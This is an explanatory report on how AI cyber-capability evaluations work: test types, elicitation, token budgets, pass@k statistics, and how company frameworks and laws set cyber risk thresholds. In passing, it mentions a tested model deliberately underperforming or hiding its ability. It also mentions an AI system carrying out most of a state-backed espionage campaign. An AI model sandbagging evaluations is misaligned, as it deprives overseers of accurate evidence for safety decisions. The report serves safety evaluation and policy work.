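# The limits of AI cyber evaluations and what they mean for setting risk thresholds

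## What are AI cyber evaluations, and how do they feed a threshold?

An AI cyber evaluation is a structured test of how well an AI model can perform tasks used in cyberattacks. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and private firms run others. Developers use the results to help decide what safeguards a model needs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to identify and manage intolerable risks from their most advanced models. Many have since published frameworks that describe a threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, every member firm's framework names advanced cyber threats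 as a key risk. Cyber evaluations supply much of the evidence on whether a model has reached the threshold.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. A model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits, so some tests measure the two separately. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists and even careful users are exposed. Nearly every company framework treats the discovery of zero-days as a major sign of danger. Defenders want the same skill, because a flaw must be found before anyone can fix it.

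### The kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a question set. The model answers questions about network protocols, cryptography or malware, and a program marks the answers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such set, SecQA. Question sets help to track a model early in its development, but a model can answer questions about an attack correctly without being able to carry it out.

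In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, inside a small self-contained system, and the model succeeds if it recovers the string. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a coding model, describes a typical case in which the flag sits on a virtual machine running flawed software, and the model must break into that software over the network to read it. CTFs are popular partly because they are easy to grade. But a CTF has a solution and the model knows what it is looking for, while real attackers have neither advantage.

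CTF challenges usually contain invented flaws. Other tests use real flaws that maintainers have already disclosed. In CVE-Bench, the model attacks real web applications with known vulnerabilities in an isolated environment. In the "one-day" version, the model receives a description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" version, it receives only a general description of the task and must find the flaw itself. The "zero-day" label is a little misleading, since the flaw is already known. ExploitGym, a later benchmark of 869 tasks, gives the model the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has to build an exploit that runs its own code on the target.

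A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two ranges built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. One is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and the other is an industrial control system that takes seven. The model has to plan a route, use what it learns on one machine when it moves to the next, and recover from dead ends, none of which is necessary for solving a single puzzle.

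Open-ended tests require a model to find new vulnerabilities in real systems. In FrontierCyber, a suite from the private testing firm Irregular, the model searches real software and hardware and tries to exploit any vulnerabilities it finds. Success on such a test is hard to dismiss, but when nobody knows in advance whether a target can be exploited, a failure may mean either that the model is weak or that the target is secure.

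In an expert-led assessment, human specialists design the test, watch it and judge the result. Sometimes they probe the model directly, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an assessment in which the company's specialists had a more limited role. They gave the model source code and standard research tools and told it to compromise a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They were not allowed to contribute their own ideas, and intervened only for safety and to validate the work. While validating it, they determined that the first browser build the model broke lacked some of the protections in the public release.

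Human uplift studies measure how much access to a model improves what a person or group can do. Researchers split volunteers at random, give one group the model and the other only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare how far each gets with the same hacking exercise. Meta's CyberSecEval 3, from 2024, includes one of the few such studies. A Frontier Model Forum report gives a non-exhaustive list of more than forty public documents on offensive cyber evaluations and marks only two as containing an uplift study, both from Meta. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models working alone, but the same report finds that almost all current thresholds concern uplift to human attackers.

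The mix of tests has shifted as models have improved. AISI began with chat-based probing in 2023, then moved to CTFs and later to simulated multi-step attacks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### What a score measures

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. In OpenAI's CTF runs, the scaffold connects the model to a Linux computer stocked with common hacking tools. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and produce in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the number of tokens serves as a measure of the computing used. Choosing the scaffold and budget is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. A score therefore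 reflects the model, the scaffold and the budget together. Budgets vary even within one organization: AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in one series of tests and up to 100 million on its ranges. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concluded, from work with Irregular, that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

AISI uses the smaller budget to calculate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls below a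 chosen level, such as 80%. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's own.

To measure what a model can do, testers also have to keep its safeguards from interfering. Companies train released models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, programs that screen what goes in and what comes out. A test with these safeguards on would partly measure the safeguards rather than the model's ability. According to OpenAI, AISI has therefore tested models on its ranges with the cyber classifiers disabled. Developers also sometimes test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which is much less inclined to refuse. If a model still refuses some requests, testers can count each refusal as a success, as OpenAI does in some of its biology tests, to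 avoid mistaking unwillingness for inability. Developers often test again with the safeguards on to measure how well the safeguards work.

Finally, a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

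pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@12 of about 72%. The formula applies to a single task, and using it on an average over many tasks can give a badly misleading result. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a set and never solves the other half. Its average pass@1 and pass@12 are both 50%, but putting p = 0.5 into the formula gives a pass@12 of more than 99.9%.

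Pass@k is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry cheaply and in private, but for one who must get into a monitored network it is pass@1, because every failed attempt costs money and may raise an alarm. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for reporting pass@1 on CVE-Bench. It reported pass@12 on its CTFs and counted a cyber-range scenario as passed if at least one of sixteen trials succeeded.

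### Who runs the tests

Developers usually test a model first, because they have it before anyone else and can remove its safeguards. AISI builds its own tasks and has tested models both before and after release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI in 2024. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Outside testers depend on the developer for early access, and the company makes the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

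### From a score to a decision

An evaluation score measures how well a model performed on a particular set of tasks. A developer has to reason through several steps to get from that score to a decision about safeguards, and any of those steps can fail even if the others hold.

1. Task score. The model solves some share of the tasks, under one scaffold and one token budget.
2. General capability. From that share the developer infers what the model could do on similar tasks elsewhere. How much capability do small budgets and weak setups hide? What can a test tell us once models solve nearly all of it? How do remembered answers and faulty grading distort scores? What if the tested model breaks the rules or hides its ability?
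3. Usefulness to an attacker. A skill that works in a test has to work against systems that somebody is guarding. How closely do test environments resemble defended networks?
4. Expected harm. This depends on who gets the model, what they could already do without it and how defenders respond. Do evaluation results predict harm from real attackers?
5. Threshold decision. The developer compares the evidence with its stated limit. What do company thresholds and laws require the tests to show, and how did developers decide that a model had crossed one?
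6. Safeguards. The decision settles which protections apply, and when. How should a threshold allow for what the tests miss?

Test scores are least informative about the move from the third step to the fourth. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a harmful outcome as lying behind a gate, which each actor climbs towards on a ladder made of money, expertise, access and tools. AI adds rungs to the ladder. The same rungs may take a criminal group with some skill and infrastructure up to the gate, leave a novice far below it, and make little difference to a state that could already reach it. A task score gives some idea of what AI adds, but no information about the resources an actor already has.

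Developers could state their limit at several points along this chain. A risk threshold states the limit as a likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise that no release will add more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a cyberattack costing a billion dollars. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or authority requires stronger safeguards. That level might be the ability to attack a well-defended network from start to finish without human help. With a capability threshold, the developer can skip the fourth step when making a decision, because it has already judged that a model with this ability would be too dangerous without protection.

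Risk thresholds concern what people care about, but estimating the risk from a given model is very hard. Capability thresholds have therefore become the most common type in company frameworks on cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues rightly object that the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the defences and attackers around it. They propose modelling probabilities explicitly, but concede that this needs data on AI-enabled attacks that is often unavailable.

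An indicator threshold is a test score that a developer takes as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI has called it a canary threshold. In the company's biology tests, for example, the threshold on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Crossing an indicator threshold does not prove that a model has the capability. In early 2026, OpenAI regarded excellent results on all three of its main cyber tests as necessary for the capability it was worried about, but not sufficient to prove it.

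### Showing an ability and ruling it out

One genuine success may be enough to show that a model has an ability. If a model has broken into a fully protected browser unaided, it can do so, regardless of its earlier failures. The remaining doubt is whether the success was genuine, since the model may have remembered the answer or found a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real target.

Ruling out a capability means concluding from evidence that a model lacks it under every prompt, scaffold and budget a capable user might try, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The GPT-6 Astra card describes evaluations as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, extra training or longer runs could bring out more. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, had objected to similar language in OpenAI's framework, arguing that the whole point of such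 tests is to find an upper bound. Both are correct, because the tests establish only a lower bound but a decision to release a model without extra safeguards requires an upper one.

Chance can also make an evaluation miss a capability, even when the setup stays the same. If a model solves a task on 3% of attempts, there is about a 61% chance that sixteen attempts will all fail. The tester will then probably record that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

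Developers sometimes rule out capabilities indirectly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two methods. A developer can show that a new model is weaker across the board than one it has already judged safe, or it can identify a bottleneck, meaning a skill the feared attack requires, and show that the model lacks it. The first method is of little use for a model that is the strongest yet, and the second stops working as models acquire the missing skills.

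The remaining verdict is that the company "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI applied stronger cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex on this basis in February 2026, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies did the same over biological weapons in 2025. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its framework, and later concluded that it had. Acting on "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof, so a company that does so consistently will impose safeguards at a lower level of ability than its written threshold describes. How much lower depends on how good its tests are.

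## What do company thresholds and laws require the tests to show?

A developer can test whether a model has crossed a threshold only if the threshold describes something a test could detect. Published thresholds vary a good deal in how testable they are, and one leading developer's main safety policy no longer contains a cyber threshold.

### The thresholds in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework's two examples of how a model might do this are automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets and automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack, for instance by installing every security update and switching off unneeded services.

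A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and "without human intervention", it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real world critical systems". The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Neither level's definition includes a test score.

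According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the first model at the Critical level, such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore has to look for the capability while it is still training the model.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google classes this as a capability threshold, but expected harm combines likelihood with severity, so the wording comes close to a risk threshold. Testing the model alone therefore couldn't show whether it had reached the threshold. Google would also have to estimate who would use the model for attacks and how much damage they would do.

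The April version introduced some lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though none of them concerns cyber. Google does set alert thresholds, which resemble indicator thresholds. A model that passes one may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If Google judges that the model's abilities are still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. Google carries out the full assessment before a model's first external release. If the model has reached the critical level for cyber, Google must protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, but it must have safeguards against misuse only for external release. This duty is narrower than the one OpenAI accepts at Critical.

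The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, has no row for cyberattacks. Its four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Frontier Model Forum's February report lists an Anthropic threshold for the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but its table describes the position in January. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy eleven days after the report came out, so the Forum's table is out of date for Anthropic.

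Anthropic's cyber tiers are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that it published in December 2025 to meet its legal duties and that also covers other risks. The scaling policy remains voluntary. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges the model's chemical and biological abilities against named thresholds. For cyber, it compares the model with earlier ones and explains its choice of safeguards, but gives no verdict against any threshold. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities, although the scaling policy did not require it to. But it is harder for outsiders to hold a company to a limit that its main policy does not state.

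As of January 2026, Meta's framework started from outcomes rather than abilities, according to Jackson and colleagues. One outcome is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. For the second outcome, Meta specified vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts an average of a month or more to find, and required the model to do the work for much less than the black-market price, in a short time, or both.

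Meta also listed an "enabling capability" for each outcome. For the network takeover, it is reliably solving complex CTF challenges at a professional level, which makes the threshold unusually easy to test. But CTF challenges have no defenders, so a model could pass this test and still fail against a defended network. The test is therefore better suited to ruling out a takeover than to showing that a model could carry one out.

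The table below compares these thresholds with four others. The wording for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Magic and G42 also dates from January 2026.

| Framework | Attacker | Target | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole operations | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model itself | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Build zero-day exploits, or devise and carry out a new attack |
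| Google | Not stated | Not stated | Add to expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |
| Meta, network takeover | The model itself | A company-sized network with best-practice protection | Take over the network from start to finish |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled actor, or a well-resourced expert | Hardened targets, in the expert's case | Help the low-skilled actor exploit major vulnerabilities, or enable the expert to use new strategies |
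| Amazon | A moderately skilled actor | Not stated | Help to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Magic | A malicious expert | Critical infrastructure, or software with unknown flaws | Cut the cost of a break-in or a new zero-day at least tenfold |
| G42 | Not stated | Secured or unsecured targets | Automate powerful attacks that could do critical damage |

The same test result can therefore put a model over the threshold in one framework but not in another. A model that automates destructive attacks on unprotected systems could cross G42's threshold without meeting either of OpenAI's Critical conditions. Some developers had no cyber threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but did not say what level of capability would be unacceptable.

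### What the industry agrees on

Despite these differences, the Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds mostly describe variations of two capabilities: significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. Most frameworks have a threshold for full or nearly full automation, and several refer to well-protected targets.

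Highly skilled attackers get much less attention. The Forum notes that frameworks generally do not discuss what models would do for state-backed groups, which could cause the most harm but may gain less at first from AI tools. Microsoft's clause about well-resourced experts is an exception. The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count many small gains spread across novices or one large gain that lets a single group mount a major attack, though a model could easily provide only one of these.

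There is less agreement about evidence. The Forum recommends that developers combine several evaluations, since a single one is unlikely to be conclusive. It lists five abilities that may serve as strong indicators: planning attacks, discovering a novel zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. The test for each is whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. But the Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results would be enough, so a developer with strong results on three of the five and weak results on the other two could not tell from the report whether the evidence was sufficient.

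Jackson and colleagues are more critical. They find that industry thresholds typically lack a basis in specific accounts of who would attack whom and how, and that many rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to empirical evidence. They want quantitative thresholds, so that a developer can tell when it is getting close to one. The criticism is fair for most of the thresholds in the table, but Magic's shows that including a number does not make a threshold testable. To find out whether a model cuts the cost of finding a zero-day tenfold, a tester would need to know what an expert now spends to find one in comparable software, and then pay experts to find more with the model's help. OpenAI's vaguer wording is easier to apply because it leaves more to judgement.

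### Undefined terms

Much of that judgement is about what a few ordinary words mean. OpenAI's Critical level depends heavily on the word "hardened", and the Forum found only limited agreement on what good security practice is. A developer could define "hardened" by publishing the target's configuration before testing, including its updates, its protections, and whether anyone is monitoring the alarms. It could then check that the target withstands attacks by a skilled human team for, say, two weeks.

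Suppose no developer has done this, and a model takes over a corporate network that has every security update and requires a second proof of identity at login, but nobody responds to its alarms. Meta gives these two protections as its examples of best practice, so one reader could reasonably call the network hardened. Another could object that it is not well defended, because a security team might have cut the intruder off on the first day.

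To test whether a model can break "many" systems, a developer needs a list of targets drawn up in advance and a success rate that counts as enough. A few successes are weak evidence about the rest of the list. If a tester picks two targets at random and the model breaks both, the lower limit on the share of the list it can break is only about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that success rate would break both targets about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Ten successes out of ten would raise the lower limit to about 74%.

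Even with a list, people may disagree about how to count. For example, a model might find a flaw in shared code that thousands of products contain and build one exploit for it. A strict reader would count this as one demonstration of skill, but an attacker would care more that the exploit works on thousands of systems.

"Critical systems" could mean systems that run essential services, such as power grids and hospitals, or any software that much else depends on. Under the narrower meaning, a developer could test the model on copies of equipment from the sectors a government lists as essential. A web browser fits only the broader meaning. Staff at power companies use browsers, and a flaw in one may give an attacker a way in, but breaking a browser does not cut off anyone's electricity. The distinction matters for Astra because OpenAI reported expert-led assessments of it against a hardened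 browser and a hardened operating system. The same announcement gives the full Critical definition, but its summary for general readers omits the word "critical" and refers only to "many well-protected systems".

The summary also weakens "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". A run in which someone helped the model twice in a week when it got stuck would meet the second wording but not the first. To test the stricter wording, a developer could list the actions that people may take, such as restarting a crashed machine, record everything they do between the first instruction and the finished attack, and reject any run in which they did something not on the list.

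An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows how much the difference matters. According to Jackson and colleagues, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations. People did the rest, so a strict reader would deny that the system worked without human intervention. Another reader would ask what the people contributed. If they merely approved each stage, the model supplied all the skill, and a less skilled group could have done the same.

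"Significant" uplift is the vaguest term. Several frameworks use "meaningful" or "material" instead, which are no clearer. The natural test is a randomised uplift study with a stated group of people, a stated task and a minimum improvement fixed in advance. Suppose that 2% of novices complete an attack exercise with ordinary resources and 6% do so with the model. The model triples the success rate, but 94% of novices still fail. Someone worried about thousands of would-be criminals will call the uplift significant, while someone worried about a particular small group may not. A study would need about 375 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

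The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, while Amazon asks what the model adds to other publicly available research and tools. A new model that is only slightly better than one anybody can already download may provide large uplift by Google's measure and close to zero by Amazon's. As public models improve, the gap between the two measures will widen.

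These ambiguities compound because a model has to satisfy every qualification at once to meet OpenAI's zero-day condition. A company that reads each word strictly will reach Critical much later than one that reads each word loosely, and both could cite the same sentence in their defence.

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving some of this open. According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance in 2024 because such tests may miss new risks or prove too conservative. Cyber tests go out of date quickly. But a developer could keep its policy general and still write down, before each round of testing, what it will count as "hardened" and how many targets make "many". That would at least prevent it from choosing the meanings after seeing the results.

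### What public rules require

The European Union has the most detailed public requirements. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to always assess four risks, including cyber offence. It describes this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The risk includes significantly lowering barriers for attackers, but the Code also leaves "significantly" open to interpretation.

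Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, with at least one tier above the current model. Each developer decides where its tiers fall. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework based mainly on this chapter. The template includes a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers, so a developer that follows it needs tests that support this forecast as well as an assessment of the current model.

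The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could manage, whereas Google promises in its framework only to "seek to apply" appropriate scaffolds, computing and other aids. Under the Code, a low score is therefore weak evidence unless the developer can show that it tried as hard as a capable criminal group would. This is difficult to prove because nobody outside the group knows how hard it would try. Google acknowledges the problem in a note on automated research, where it accepts that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out abilities than it puts into assessing risk.

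The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Anthropic engages outside evaluators under its compliance framework and gives them different versions of a model, including versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 itself.

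California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also describe the thresholds they use and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law does not specify which tests to run.

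It does set a scale of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, and the cyber item covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That item is much narrower than most company thresholds. If a model helped a criminal gang cause $2 billion in damage, but the gang directed it throughout, the attack would fall outside the item, even though most companies say they are worried about this sort of uplift.

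New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks but let them set their own cyber thresholds. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

These laws have encouraged companies to keep separate documents for their legal duties and their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act, and states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also separates its compliance framework from its scaling policy. When a company announces that a model is High or Critical, it is therefore applying its own policy, and a regulator would have to ask separately whether the company had met its legal duties.

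The US government also had a deadline of 1 August 2026 for a classified process to benchmark AI models. OpenAI's announcement a month later that Astra was Critical cites public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, but mentions no results from that process. Classified tests could use targets and knowledge of real attackers that companies lack. But outsiders could not use the results to check a company's judgment unless officials published at least their conclusions.

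Neither the EU Code nor the two state laws set a test score or a level of cyber ability at which a developer must add safeguards. California specifies a scale of harm and the EU specifies the form of the tiers, but developers choose the level of ability themselves. Anthropic defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that rigid technical requirements may stop making sense as the technology changes. Yet its scaling policy acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It suggests that the best answer is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In the shorter term, auditors or other independent bodies might review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

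## How much capability do small budgets and weak setups hide?

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a capable user could draw out. It makes the model look weaker than it is, so a developer that ignores it may release a dangerous model with too little protection. Anyone reviewing a developer's argument that a model is safe therefore has to ask how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

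Tests can understate a model's capability for several reasons. Testers may stop a run before the model has finished, allow too few attempts, or provide a poor scaffold or the wrong tools. The model may reason too little before it acts, or refuse part of the task. It could also underperform deliberately, which calls for different checks. And most tests leave out the help a skilled person could give.

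The size of the gap depends on which user the testers have in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated attacker would do. But further improvement is always possible, so the paper finds no clear stopping point. Testers could be cautious and try harder than any likely attacker, though the paper considers this probably too conservative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that ties the resources for elicitation to those of the attackers the developer is worried about, and suggests that the developer should state what it assumes those resources are.

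### Token budgets

Researchers have measured the effect of the token budget more carefully than any other source of the gap. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study of models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each made up of an action by the model and the response to it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run, and Irregular used a similar method.

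Extra budget rarely helped earlier models, which lost track of their progress and did not recover from mistakes. Newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling adds the same amount, about 5.4 points, it would need around 650 million tokens to reach 50%. Even a large budget may therefore leave some ability undiscovered, and the number of tokens needed to find it rises steeply.

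AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to more models and subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes the method. AISI ran each of 71 CTF tasks five times with a limit of 50 million tokens and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it captured the flag. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by t, so AISI did not need separate runs for each budget. For example, a run that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at any smaller budget and a success at any larger one.

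This method assumes that a model with a small token budget would work the same way as one with a large budget until its tokens ran out. A model told that its budget was small might solve some tasks using fewer tokens. The curve would then understate what the model can do on a small budget and overstate the benefit of a larger one.

About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some required up to 50 million. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues included were still improving at the 50-million limit, but the threshold for "improving" was low. A model qualifies if its success rate is rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 runs per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough.

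AISI's corporate-network range, The Last Ones, has no active defenders, but AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts when AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, but a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded that the same model could not finish it.

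McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they compared on this range were still improving at 100 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to find their limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, probably because the later steps were beyond it. Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, though it did not complete every step in every run. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is too weak for the task or that it has nearly mastered it.

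The benefit of a larger budget varies by subject. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A model that has written an exploit can usually do this by running it.

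### Time horizons and the pace of progress

A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve each one. The results fit a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b

Here a is a constant, and b is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the human time raises the tokens needed by 62% to 100%. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. These round numbers are only a loose guide, because they rise faster than the formula allows. Under the formula, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Individual tasks also vary a good deal around the trend.

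The token budget has a large effect on time horizons because long tasks need more tokens. For the strongest models, AISI estimates that the 80% time horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because AISI had few long tasks when it published its earlier estimates. The longest took experts 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI also said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Unless it has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond anything the models attempted. The increase is still probably large, because another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

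The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's news report on the study, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A government that plans from the smaller-budget trend will expect dangerous abilities later than they arrive.

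The trends differ because newer models gain more from extra tokens. They solve harder tasks, succeed more consistently, and use fewer tokens on some tasks. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, but on average the error from a fixed token cap grows with each generation. A safety margin that was wide enough for last year's model may therefore be too narrow for this year's.

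Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar effect with different tasks. It drew on seven benchmarks, and ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate time estimates for 291 tasks (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). The 50% time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

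Each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about 69% in Lyptus's study and 57% in AISI's. The agreement is encouraging, though the two organisations used different tasks, models and success rates. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary, describes Lyptus's larger-budget result as coming from a re-run of the tasks the model had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as more tokens, and some of the gain would have appeared even at the old budget.

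### Trying again

A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts has about a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, according to the pass@k formula (1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56). The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not if they share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scaffold includes a tool the target requires, and that the model succeeds on half its attempts with the tool and never without it. A single attempt still has a 5% chance of success, but 16 attempts with the same scaffold have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, because there is a 90% chance that the tool is missing from all of them. In that case, an attacker would gain more from changing the scaffold than from making more attempts.

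Independence also fails when an attempt changes the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of what has happened. Someone who has a copy of a program can attack it offline as often as they like, but a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block an address that sends suspicious requests. The formula overstates the attacker's chances when failed attempts trigger defenses like these.

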